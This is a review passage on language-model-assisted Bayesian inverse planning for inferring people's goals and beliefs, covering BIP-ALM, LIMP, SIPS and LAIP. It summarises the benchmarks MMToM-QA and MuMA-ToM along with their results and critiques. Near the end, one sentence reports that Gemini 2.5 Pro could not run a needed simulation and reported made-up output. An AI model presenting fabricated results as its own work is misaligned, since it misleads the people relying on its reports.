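To estimate how likely a person in a furnished flat is to open a certain cupboard, a planner must consider where else she could look, what she might find there and what she would do next. If she has 20 options at each step, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions, and an inverse planner has to repeat the search for every hypothesis and every action it observes. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, identified this search as the computational bottleneck of inverse planning and used a language model to estimate how likely each action is instead. They named their system BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models).

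A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word. BIP-ALM gives the model a prompt stating a goal, a belief and the state of the scene, then uses the probability that the observed action comes next in the text as the action likelihood. Learning how people with various goals and beliefs behave is slow, but it happens only once, during training. After that, computing each likelihood takes a single pass through the model.

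### From a video clip to a ratio

In one of the study's examples, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. BIP-ALM receives a video of her and a written description of the flat and her actions. It has to judge whether she thinks there is a water glass in the microwave, assuming she has been trying to get one.

BIP-ALM first converts the video and text into symbols. A vision program builds a three-dimensional map of each video frame and records which objects are inside or close to which others, and which containers are open. GPT-4 translates the text into the same notation, such as `In(plate, microwave)` for a fact and `walk towards kitchen` for an action, and turns each of the two possible answers into a hypothesis. BIP-ALM then merges the two descriptions. The video shows where Elizabeth is and what she walks past, while the text supplies the contents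 of closed containers. Where the two conflict, BIP-ALM keeps the text's version, because the vision program is more likely to be wrong. Finally, it divides the video into one step per action and updates the list of facts at each step.

Next, BIP-ALM reconstructs what Elizabeth could have known. For each object, her belief starts as a list of all the places where it might be, with equal probabilities. When she sees into a place and the object isn't there, BIP-ALM removes that place from the list. To represent the hypothesis that she thinks there is no water glass in the microwave, it removes the microwave from her list for the glass. It then compares how likely the action is with the microwave removed and with some other place removed. If the action is least likely when the microwave is missing from the list, BIP-ALM concludes that she thinks the glass could be in the microwave.

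The final calculation compares the two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂:

P(H₁ | evidence) ÷ P(H₂ | evidence) = ratio for the last action × ratio for the current belief × product of the ratios for all earlier actions

Each ratio on the right divides a probability under H₁ by the corresponding probability under H₂, so an overall result above 1 favours H₁. The belief ratio compares how well each hypothetical belief follows from what the person has seen. For earlier actions, the system uses its own reconstruction of her beliefs, since the question concerns only what she believes now. The formula has no prior for the goals, so it treats them as equally probable.

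For Elizabeth, the language model assigned opening the microwave a probability 1.82 times as high if she thought a water glass might be inside. BIP-ALM therefore correctly attributed a false belief to her, while GPT-4 chose the answer that matched the microwave's real contents. With equal priors, that ratio gives a posterior of 0.65. In another example, Karen opens an oven containing a cupcake and a plate, then closes it without taking anything. BIP-ALM had to decide whether she wanted a salmon or a plate, and the ratio for her two actions was 1.32 in favour of the salmon, which gives a posterior of only 0.57. A hand-built planner would nearly rule out the plate, because a person who wanted one would have taken it. The test has two options and scores only the choice, so a ratio of 1.32 earns the same score as near-certainty.

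The example of Karen also points to a flaw in how BIP-ALM computes the likelihoods. According to Jin and colleagues, the language model at first assigned a higher probability to her opening the oven if she wanted a plate, because there was a plate inside. If Karen had not yet looked in the oven, its contents could not have influenced her. In a POMDP, an agent's choice depends on her goal and her belief. BIP-ALM's prompt also contains the true state of the scene, which the language model can use to predict that people will go wherever the object really is. This may help explain why the system does much worse on false beliefs than on true ones.

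### MMToM-QA and its seven kinds of question

MMToM-QA, the benchmark the paper is named after, has 134 videos of a person looking for things in a simulated flat. Each video shows 36 actions on average. The researchers wrote 600 two-option questions about these videos, half about beliefs and half about goals.

In two kinds of belief question, the clip stops as the person is about to open a container. The question is whether, if she wants a particular object she has not yet seen, she thinks it is inside. The object is there in the true-belief questions but not in the false-belief ones. The right answer is "yes" in both cases, because otherwise she would have little reason to open the container. The answers to the remaining belief questions depend on the person's earlier actions. If a man who wants salmon passes the fridge, searches several cupboards without success and still doesn't return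 to the fridge, he probably doesn't think the salmon is in it.

Goal questions ask which of two objects the person wants. In the first type, the person walks past one object towards a container that holds the other. In the second, the question states that the person does *not* think a certain object is in the container they are approaching, so they must want something else. In the third, as in the example of Karen, the person opens a container and closes it again. The fourth type asks about an object further along the person's path, so the answer depends on which way they are heading.

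The table shows the percentage of correct answers when video and text are both available. BIP-ALM ran on a trained version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Guessing would score 50%.

| Question | People | BIP-ALM | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: true | 95.8 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Belief: false | 96.7 | 68.0 | 13.0 |
| Belief: implied by earlier actions | 100 | 85.0 | 59.0 |
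| Goal: belief is true | 90.0 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Goal: belief is false | 91.7 | 77.3 | 26.7 |
| Goal: container opened and closed | 83.3 | 72.0 | 4.0 |
| Goal: direction of travel | 88.9 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 76.7 | 44.0 |

GPT-4V scored 94% on true beliefs but only 13% on false ones, which is too low to come from guessing. One would expect these scores from a system that usually reports where the object really is. GPT-4's result was even more extreme on one type of question in the text-only version of the test. When a person opened and closed a container, it identified the likelier goal in only two of 75 questions (2.7%). Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 assumed the goal had to be one of the objects in the container, and failed to recognise that the person had looked inside, learned something and moved on.

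Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's text-only score from 48.0% to 66.2%, not far below BIP-ALM's text-only score of 70.5%. But GPT-4 still got every open-and-close question wrong.

The answer key deserves some caution because it favours systems that use inverse planning, the method that produced it. To create the questions, the researchers wrote an "ideal observer" program with access to what the simulated person saw and to the planner that controlled her. The program simulated her behaviour under each possible goal and belief and ruled out the hypotheses that did not fit her actions. Each question pairs a surviving hypothesis with one that the program ruled out. The official answer is therefore the program's conclusion, which may not be the goal that the simulated person actually had. Still, the key evidently agrees with ordinary judgement. In a study of 180 people, for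 each of the 120 questions tested, most respondents chose the official answer.

### Where BIP-ALM's advantage comes from

BIP-ALM differs from a plain language model in that it performs the Bayesian calculation and uses a language model with special training. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-J, an open model of similar size, on 20,000 examples from 1,000 other simulated videos. Each example gave the state of the flat, a goal and a belief, and the models learned to predict the person's next action. The training examples included no questions from the benchmark.

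In the text-only results, BIP-ALM's structure and the training each added about ten percentage points. GPT-J scored 50.7% when it answered the questions directly, 61.0% when it supplied likelihoods to BIP-ALM without the training, and 71.7% with the training. For Llama 2, the figures were 50.3%, 60.5% and 70.5%. The gain from the structure includes the effect of using GPT-4 to translate the text.

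BIP-ALM's structure alone was not enough for the open-and-close questions. With video and text, it answered only 16.0% of them correctly using the untrained GPT-J and 29.3% using the untrained Llama 2. Training the language models raised these scores to 56.0% and 72.0%. The untrained models apparently made the same mistake as GPT-4 about what a person does after finding the wrong thing in a cupboard, and this led to wrong answers when their estimates were used in Bayes' rule.

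Jin and colleagues also tested BIP-ALM on real people. Three participants who had never seen the system controlled a figure in two new simulated flats and pursued assigned goals. The resulting 40 videos yielded 120 questions. BIP-ALM scored 77.0% and GPT-4V 48.9%, so the method had not merely learned the quirks of the simulator's planner. With so few questions, BIP-ALM's true accuracy could easily be seven points higher or lower. Three people searching for assigned objects with on-screen controls are also a narrow sample of human behaviour.

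The researchers list three failures. BIP-ALM cannot fill in facts that the video doesn't show. It reasons only about symbols, whereas some questions require a sense of where a person's path is leading. And the language model sometimes plans badly, which makes its likelihoods wrong. The second weakness is hard to see in the scores, though, because the Llama 2 version got 80% of the direction-of-travel questions right, its best result on any kind of goal question. The vision program also received the exact outlines of objects and the exact positions of people from the simulator, so the scores leave out many of the errors that a real camera system would add.

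### Small models that steer large ones

If bad likelihoods are the problem, a larger language model is an obvious remedy, since it should know more about how people behave. It also costs far more to train. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, found a way to train only a small model and transfer the effect to a large one. Their scalable Bayesian planner keeps BIP-ALM's symbols and its comparison of two hypotheses, but computes the likelihood of each action from three language models:

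steered probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained small model's probability ÷ untrained small model's probability)

The fraction measures how much training changed the small model's estimate. If training doubled the probability of an action, the formula doubles the large model's estimate, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose a woman who wants a salmon has just opened an oven and found only a plate. The probabilities in this example are invented.

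| Next action | Large model | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Steered result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the oven | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Take the plate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Walk away and leave it open | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The large model rated closing the oven and taking the plate as equally likely. After steering, closing the oven was about five times as likely as taking the plate.

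Zhang and colleagues used models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All the versions in this table do the same Bayesian calculation on MMToM-QA with video and text, and differ only in where the likelihoods come from.

| Source of the likelihoods | All questions (%) | Container opened and closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion, untrained | 69.4 | 21.3 |
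| 8 billion, trained | 75.7 | 62.7 |
| 70 billion, trained | 71.9 | 29.3 |
| 70 billion, steered by the 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| 405 billion, steered by the 8 billion | 81.3 | 76.5 |

The best version beat BIP-ALM's 76.7% by 4.6 points. However, Zhang and colleagues averaged over the seven kinds of question, while Jin and colleagues averaged over belief and goal questions. Averaged the same way, the advantage is a little over five points. The largest model without special training did worse than the trained model with a fiftieth of its parameters, and it made the familiar mistake about closed containers. Steered by even smaller models, with four billion parameters, the 70-billion-parameter model reached about 78.5%.

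The paper presents steering as better than training a large model directly. The difference is large for Llama 3.1 (79.4% against 71.9%) but small for the later Llama 3.3 (82.0% against 80.2%). The researchers attribute the poor result of direct training to the difficulty of finding good settings for large models. The stronger argument for steering is that it takes less computation. Training the small model took about eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, whereas they estimate that training the 405-billion-parameter model would need at least 50. The pair of 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models answered a question in about a second and a half.

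Zhang and colleagues also report that the planner works in "unseen scenarios" such as a medieval castle and outer space, where the largest version scored about 80%. They made these scenarios by renaming the contents of the original flat. In the fairy-tale version, for instance, the fridge becomes a cooling box and the remote control becomes a magic wand. The person still searches containers for objects, and the questions are of the same seven kinds. The test therefore shows that the planner does not depend on particular words, but not that it can handle a new kind of situation.

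Reasoning models available at the time still scored below the planner. From text alone, DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, compared with 77.8% for the planner. Newer models have improved unevenly. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* that GPT-5.4 on its own answers 98.0% of the belief questions correctly but only 49.7% of the goal questions.

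### Two people who help, hinder or mislead each other

BIP-ALM models only one person, who wants an object and has beliefs about where it is. When two people interact, their actions may depend on what each thinks the other wants. If Alice puts a book on Bob's desk, she may be tidying up for him or hiding the book from him, and an observer cannot tell which without knowing where she thinks Bob wants it. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system for such cases, LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning).

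The formal basis is the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. It adds other agents' minds to the things an agent can have beliefs about, and builds this up in levels:

- Level 0: the state of the physical world.
- Level 1: the state of the world, the other agent's level-0 belief, and the other agent's goal.

Suppose Kevin is looking for a magazine that could be in any of three places. Jessica's level-1 belief must cover where the magazine is (three possibilities), where Kevin thinks it is (four, if he is either sure of one place or has no idea), and whether he wants the magazine or something else (two). Her belief therefore assigns a probability to each of 24 combinations. If Kevin's beliefs about Jessica's intentions also mattered, the model would need another level, with a belief like hers inside every version of his mind. Earlier multi-agent inverse planners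 could do these calculations only in simple settings such as small grids.

LIMP avoids most of this work by putting everything that both people have said and done so far in the prompt and relying on the language model to take account of it. It never computes what Jessica thinks Kevin believes. LIMP uses the interactive POMDP to determine which mental states to consider, but does not solve one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this approach requires a lot of computation for long events and that the system goes no deeper than two levels.

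GPT-4o writes one hypothesis for each answer option. The hypotheses are in plain English, so nobody has to design a symbolic notation or train a language model on it. Each one covers what the person believes about the physical world, her social goal (to help, to hinder or to act independently), and what she thinks the other person wants.

The description of events is in plain English too. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists what each person does in the video. Small objects are often hidden by a hand or a door, so it is instructed to write "grab some object" when it cannot identify one. GPT-4o then infers the object from the accompanying text. If the conversation is about juice, the object is probably the juice. This step raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. GPT-4o also infers where things were at the start. For example, if Alice takes a carrot out of the fridge, the carrot must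 have been there.

Finally, LIMP scores each hypothesis by multiplying its prior by the likelihood of every action and every remark:

P(hypothesis | events) ∝ P(hypothesis) × product of action likelihoods × product of remark likelihoods

BIP-ALM can get the probability of a whole action from its language model, but GPT-4o provides only the probabilities of its top few candidates for the next word. LIMP therefore describes the action or remark to GPT-4o, offers the options "A) Likely" and "B) Unlikely", and uses the probability of the answer "A" as the likelihood. This is not quite the likelihood that Bayes' rule requires. True likelihoods add up to 1 over all the things a person might do, so under a vague hypothesis that allows for many actions, each action must have a low probability. Because LIMP rates each action separately, all of them can be rated likely under a vague hypothesis, and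 the hypothesis isn't penalized for being vague.

### One question about a missing magazine

In one of the benchmark's examples, Kevin asks where the magazine might be, and Jessica says she found one in the bedroom cabinet. The video shows Kevin going to the cabinet and finding no magazine. The reader has to assume that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet and decide whether she was trying to help Kevin, trying to prevent him from finding the magazine, or indifferent to what he wanted.

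All three hypotheses say that Jessica believes there is no magazine in the cabinet and that Kevin is looking for one. They differ only in her social goal. LIMP must therefore judge how likely her reply would be in each case. With invented ratings and equal priors, the calculation might go like this:

| Jessica's social goal | Rating of her reply as "likely" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Help Kevin | 0.05 | 0.04 |
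| Hinder Kevin | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Indifferent | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Somebody who wants to help does not knowingly send a person to the wrong place, so the answer is that Jessica was hindering him.

Language models that answered directly often got questions like this wrong. In a similar one, Jessica sends Michael to a fridge that she knows contains no beer. Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that she was probably helping, because she had answered his question and had not tried to stop him. Shi and colleagues argue that language models are much better at producing a lie for a character who wants to mislead somebody than at recognising one. If so, inverse planning helps by replacing the difficult question of why she said something with several easier ones, such as whether a person who wanted to mislead him would say it.

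### What the MuMA-ToM scores show

MuMA-ToM has 225 short interactions between two people in a simulated home and 900 questions, divided equally among beliefs about objects, social goals, and beliefs about the other person's goal. Each question has three options, so random guessing would be right a third of the time on average. In 150 of the interactions, the two people talk. In the other 75, the story is split between the text and the video, so both are needed. The human scores come from 18 people, who together answered 90 of the questions.

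| Question (% correct) | People | LIMP | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about an object | 98.9 | 93.4 | 78.9 | 67.9 |
| Social goal | 94.4 | 67.7 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| Belief about the other's goal | 87.1 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| All questions | 93.5 | 76.6 | 56.4 | 50.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall among the systems without inverse planning. BIP-ALM, which cannot represent social goals, scored 33.9%, about the same as guessing. The open model LLaVA 1.6 34B matched LIMP on beliefs about objects, with 93.6%, but scored only 37.2% on social goals. Most of the language models could tell what a helpful person believed, since a helpful person says what she thinks, but they struggled when the question stated that the person was trying to hinder someone.

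Shi and colleagues ran two checks to find the source of LIMP's advantage. GPT-4o scored 53.2% even when given a correct list of everyone's actions, so misperceiving the actions was not its main problem. LIMP scored 55.3% without inverse planning, so the step in which the system rates each action under each hypothesis added about 21 points. This is the best evidence in the paper for the hybrid approach, because it shows that the same language model does much better when it judges how likely actions are than when it infers mental states directly.

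LIMP's advantage depends on a capable language model. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-4o as the judge of actions, LIMP scored 33.0%, no better than guessing. According to the researchers, the small model did not understand what hindering was, so it could not predict what a person who wanted to hinder would do. The scalable Bayesian planner, which used the same small model after training to steer the 405-billion-parameter one, reached 75.3%, nearly level with LIMP using GPT-4o. Plain language models have since improved on the benchmark, and Liao and colleagues report 85.5% for GPT-5.4 without any hybrid method.

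Mistakes about what happened can still reverse LIMP's conclusions. In one case, Sarah tells Michael that there is wine in the bathroom cabinet, though she knows there isn't. Gemini wrongly reported that Michael took wine out of the cabinet. LIMP therefore inferred that the wine had been there all along and that Sarah was honestly trying to help.

### What the questions give away

The reader of the magazine question learns from its wording that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet. A real-life onlooker would not know this, and the difference changes the answer. Suppose that people asked where something is try to help 80% of the time, hinder 10% of the time and are indifferent the rest, and that there is a 20% chance that Jessica sincerely but wrongly believes the magazine is in the cabinet. If she is mistaken, her reply is what a helpful person would say, so the ratings for helping and hindering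 swap. Allowing for both possibilities, the probability that she was trying to help is 0.63, and the probability that she was hindering is 0.26. If the onlooker were sure she knew the truth, the same priors would make hindering the most likely, at 0.56.

The same events often fit several combinations of belief and motive, so Shi and colleagues fixed some of the mental states to give each question one right answer. Questions about a person's belief state or imply her social goal, and questions about her social goal state her belief. When the question is about what she thinks the other person wants, each option pairs that belief with a social goal. In the paper's example, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. One option says that she thought David already had the book where he wanted it and moved it to help him. Another says that she thought he wanted it on the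 coffee table and put it there to hinder him. Neither is coherent, so the right answer is the remaining option, that she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it there to help. The options don't include the possibility that she knew he wanted it on the desk and moved it out of spite.

MMToM-QA gives similar help. Its belief questions state what the person is looking for, and its goal questions offer two objects, one of which the ideal observer has already ruled out. An open version of the task would have far more hypotheses, because a typical flat in the benchmark has about 16 places where an object could be and 12 types of object. If a belief is a list of the places where the desired object might be, there are 65,535 possible beliefs about it and nearly 800,000 combinations of goal and belief. BIP-ALM scores two of these combinations, and its language model reduces the computation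 needed to evaluate each one, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations or suggest which ones are worth evaluating.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, that researchers had evaluated BIP-ALM and LIMP only on multiple-choice questions, and they describe open-ended answers as an unsolved problem for these methods. The scores show that a language model can supply useful action likelihoods when someone has already narrowed the explanations to two or three, which nobody has done in a story like Tom's.

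## Language models that supply the possible goals: goal priors and LAIP

Bayes' rule can only compare hypotheses that someone has listed, so a flatmate who hears Tom creep down the hall must first think of possible motives. A language model can help because its training text contains many accounts of people coming home late. It can suggest a dozen reasons someone might take off their shoes and indicate which are common.

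Inverse planning can use such suggestions as a prior, which estimates how probable each goal is before the person acts, or as a proposal, which determines which goals the planner considers at all. In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) used language models for both purposes, as stand-ins for the background knowledge that people bring to a scene. They found the models usefully more informative than a prior based on structure alone, but they published only an abstract without figures, so the size of the gain is unknown. A gain is plausible because a simple prior can miss what people usually want. The prior that Ying and colleagues wrote for NIPE depends only on distance, which works for trophies on an obstacle course, but in a kitchen at breakfast it would rate a nearby bottle of bleach as a more likely goal than the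 coffee across the room.

### Cheap guesses and a planner to filter them

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied ways to propose possible goals in a game called Block Words, where a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer tries to guess the word early. Nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words, and an exact inverse planner has to simulate a player aiming for each one. Their program, open-ended SIPS (Sequential Inverse Plan Search), uses sequential Monte Carlo to track only a handful of candidate words at a time. After each move, it proposes new words that would complete a partly built tower, checks how well each explains all the moves so far, updates the weights of its earlier guesses, and resamples the collection down to a fixed size.

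The weight of a newly proposed word is:

weight = P(word) × P(moves so far | word) ÷ Q(word)

Q(word) is the probability that the proposal suggests that word. Dividing by it prevents a word from gaining weight just because the proposal suggests it often. If the proposal suggests "pink" ten times as often as "think", the division makes each copy of "pink" count a tenth as much as each copy of "think".

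Suppose the player puts an *i* on top of *nk*, which suggests "pink", and then puts a *t* on top of the *p*. The tower still reads "ink", so a program that only completes words would keep suggesting "pink". But a player who needed the *p* probably wouldn't cover it, so the planner gives the move a low likelihood under "pink", and "pink" soon stops being a likely goal.

The proposals came from a simple statistical model of letter sequences. The researchers planned to use language models in later work, but the simpler proposals made it easier to separate the contributions of guessing and planning. They recruited 100 people, who each watched eight of 16 games and could add or remove guesses as the tower grew. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical distributions, open-ended SIPS with two hypotheses scored 0.35 against people's guesses. Exact inference scored 0.31, and word completion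 without planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two halves of the human sample scored only 0.44 against each other.

These differences are small, and the researchers had tuned the program to match people. The contrasts between types of game are more convincing. In games like the "pink" example, people and SIPS were considerably more accurate than word completion alone, which suggests that people consider whether a move makes sense. In games whose opening moves pointed to the wrong word, people and the two-hypothesis program stuck with early guesses such as "atom" and "custom", a mistake that exact inference should avoid.

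The quality of the guesses also mattered. When the proposal completed a randomly chosen tower, it gave the right word an average probability of about 0.07. Filtering by the planner raised this to 0.12 with two hypotheses and 0.16 with 50. A better proposal, which completed the tower the player had just touched, reached 0.16 after filtering with only two. A good planner can therefore compensate for poor guesses, but only if it has many more of them to filter. *Research Statement* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) reports that the method takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action and matches the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals.

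### LAIP and the closed restaurant

Words are unusually convenient goals, because a dictionary lists them all. Gelpí and colleagues used a language model to write the list for less tidy situations. Their system, LAIP (LLM-Augmented Inverse Planning), works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the situation, writes 20 hypotheses about what the person prefers, and gives each a prior.
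2. Before each action, the model receives the person's location, what is visible from there and where the person can go. In a separate call for each hypothesis, it reasons from the person's point of view and estimates the probability of each possible action.
3. Once the person acts, an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule. The posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

LAIP has no planner and no explicit belief update, so the language model has to infer both what the person knows and what someone with that knowledge would do. In the restaurant studies, the program rescales the estimated action probabilities so that they add up to 1, which LIMP does not do.

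The restaurant task is a variation on the food-truck experiments. A person starts in a room from which only a Chinese restaurant is visible, walks past it until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. A Mexican restaurant is also open. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the person probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, but if it is open, no firm ranking explains the detour. The table below shows the reasoning for four hypotheses with equal priors and invented likelihoods.

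| Hypothesis | Walks past Chinese | Turns back if Japanese is closed | Posterior | Turns back if Japanese is open | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Japanese, then Mexican, then Chinese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chinese first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

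Gelpí and colleagues ran LAIP on GPT-4o and compared it with four ways of prompting the same model. ReAct and Reflexion are general-purpose methods that make a language model reason or review its work in rounds. The middle column gives the probability assigned to the correct ranking when the Japanese restaurant was closed. The last column gives the combined probability of three hypotheses that fit the case where it was open: the person chooses at random, chooses according to plans for after lunch, or takes whatever is convenient.

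| Method | Japanese closed (%) | Japanese open (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| One step-by-step prompt | 11.9 | 28.6 |
| ReAct | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Reflexion | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| Plain prompt | 1.2 | 12.6 |

A uniform distribution over the 20 hypotheses would have given 5% and 15%, so the plain prompt did worse than making no inference. ReAct and Reflexion grew more confident that the person preferred Chinese food. The person did end up at the Chinese restaurant, but that preference doesn't explain why they first walked past it.

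The comparison shows that GPT-4o weighs hypotheses better when LAIP breaks the task into steps. It barely tests whether GPT-4o can generate the right hypotheses, because every method received the same list. The prompt that produced the list also asked which food the person liked best, second best and third best. Three foods have only six possible rankings, so a list of 20 could easily include the right one. The main results also used equal priors, so they don't test the quality of the model's own priors.

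### Who should do the arithmetic?

In their second study, Gelpí and colleagues tried seven language models on ten different walks through the same building, again with a fixed set of hypotheses. For comparison, they wrote an optimal model of a person who starts out 95% sure that each restaurant is open, heads for their favourite by the shortest route, and makes a random move 1% of the time. The table gives each method's correlation with the optimal model's posterior. The second column of figures shows the results when the language model received all the priors and likelihoods and had to compute the posterior itself.

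| Language model | LAIP, ordinary arithmetic | LAIP, language model updates | All steps in one prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

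The two strongest models multiplied and normalised the probabilities about as well as a calculator, and GPT-4o did slightly better than one. The weaker models could not do this reliably, and the posteriors from GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 were unrelated to the optimal ones, even though their likelihoods gave correlations above 0.6 when a program did the arithmetic. On a separate measure, the probability given to the best-supported hypotheses, using a program produced a statistically significant benefit only for Mixtral and Gemma 2, partly because the study had only five runs for each walk. Even with exact arithmetic, the weaker models did not match GPT-4o, because their likelihoods were worse.

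The correlations measure agreement with an ideal reasoner. Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgements for this task. They inferred that people would agree with LAIP because a similar ideal model had matched people's judgements in the food-truck studies.

Later work suggests that the arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran and colleagues, 2025) tested five families of language models and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared newer models with and without reasoning. In one task, the models had to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements, given the prior for each of eight classes and the exact probabilities linking classes to results. Without reasoning, their posteriors soon drifted far from the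 correct ones, but with reasoning, three openly available models came close to the exact answer however many measurements they had. Their few errors were numerical slips.

A harder version had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one and reported made-up output. With access to a Python environment, it wrote and ran a suitable simulation, and its results matched those of the reference program. Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need strict external control of belief updates.

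An ordinary program is still the sensible choice for a system like LAIP, because multiplying 20 pairs of numbers takes almost no computation, while the reasoning models often wrote thousands of words rechecking a correct answer. The protein task also supplied the likelihoods, and estimating those is the hard part of inferring a person's goals. A model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly will still get Tom's goals wrong if its likelihoods don't match how people behave when they want to avoid a flatmate.

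### Household goals and a surprise party

Gelpí and colleagues also ran LAIP with GPT-4 on the 300 goal questions in MMToM-QA, the benchmark about people searching a flat. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly using text alone.

| Goal question | People | LAIP | BIP-ALM (GPT-J) | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief is true | 85.8 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 48.0 |
| Belief is false | 76.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 42.7 |
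| Container opened and closed | 65.0 | 80.4 | 30.7 | 2.7 |
| Direction of travel | 68.3 | 64.3 | 70.7 | 42.7 |
| All goal questions | 74.0 | 67.5 | 61.7 | 34.0 |

LAIP's overall lead over BIP-ALM comes entirely from the questions about containers that a person opens and closes again. On the other three question types, LAIP averages 63% and BIP-ALM 72%. The container result is still striking because GPT-4 evidently could predict that someone who finds the wrong thing in a cupboard will close the door, but it did not use that ability when asked directly what the person wanted.

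LAIP did no better than chance on the false-belief questions. One reason may be that LAIP, unlike BIP-ALM, keeps no explicit record of where the person thinks each object might be. Each question also lists the two possible goals, so this benchmark doesn't test LAIP's ability to propose goals.

LAIP had to generate both the preferences and the actions in only one test, which used a single story. Carol is planning a surprise party for her colleague Alice and wants to learn what food Alice likes by watching her eat. A second language model, Gemma 2, plays Alice, whose true preferences include Thai and Indian food. Carol sees four meals: one at the office food court, one in a district with Chinese, Thai and Malaysian restaurants, one in a small town with little but fast food, and one on a day when Alice feels sick. Alice acts on her preferences only once, when she chooses Thai food.

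LAIP, running on GPT-4o, gave Thai and Indian food a combined probability of 0.371, compared with 0.047 for a plain prompt. (The posteriors listed in the paper's appendix give 0.374 and 0.026.) The plain prompt gave a combined probability of 0.622 to three hypotheses about comfort food, cheap meals and simple home cooking. It treated Alice's meals as direct evidence of her tastes, whereas LAIP accounted for the limited choice of food in a small town.

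This is a sensible inference, but one story is weak evidence, and the probabilities are puzzling. LAIP rated Indian food (0.185) almost as high as Thai (0.189), although Alice never chose an Indian meal and none of the scenes mentioned an Indian restaurant. Mexican food came third, at 0.145, with no more support than Indian. Some of LAIP's success with Indian food may therefore be luck. The hypotheses also overlap. A person can love both Thai and Indian food and also be a "spicy food fanatic", but LAIP applies Bayes' rule as if only one hypothesis could be true, and so splits the probability among them.

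Another difficulty is that Alice may do something LAIP did not foresee. At each meal, the language model simulates six possible actions and estimates how likely each is under every hypothesis. If Alice's actual choice isn't among the six, LAIP has no likelihood for it. The system therefore converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the cosine similarity between the real action and each simulated one. A softmax turns the six similarities into weights:

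likelihood of the observed action = sum of (weight of simulated action × its likelihood under the hypothesis)

As printed in the paper, the formula would greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose one simulated action matches Alice's choice with a similarity of 0.9 and the other five have a similarity of 0.5. The match gets a weight of only 0.23, and each of the others gets 0.15. If one hypothesis gives the matching action a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.04, the evidence should favour the first by 20 to 1. But if the first hypothesis gives each other action a probability of 0.04, and the second gives one of them 0.8 and the rest 0.04, the weighted likelihoods favour the first by only about 1.4 to 1. Four such updates could not easily produce the differences between the published posteriors, so the program may weight close matches more heavily than the printed formula does, or unequal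 priors may explain part of the differences.

Text similarity can also miss differences in meaning. "Alice orders the curry" and "Alice decides against the curry" share most of their words but support opposite conclusions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that uses one language model call to predict what a human partner would do under each goal. It then uses another call, rather than text similarity, to judge how well those predictions fit what the partner did.

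### When the true goal is not on the list

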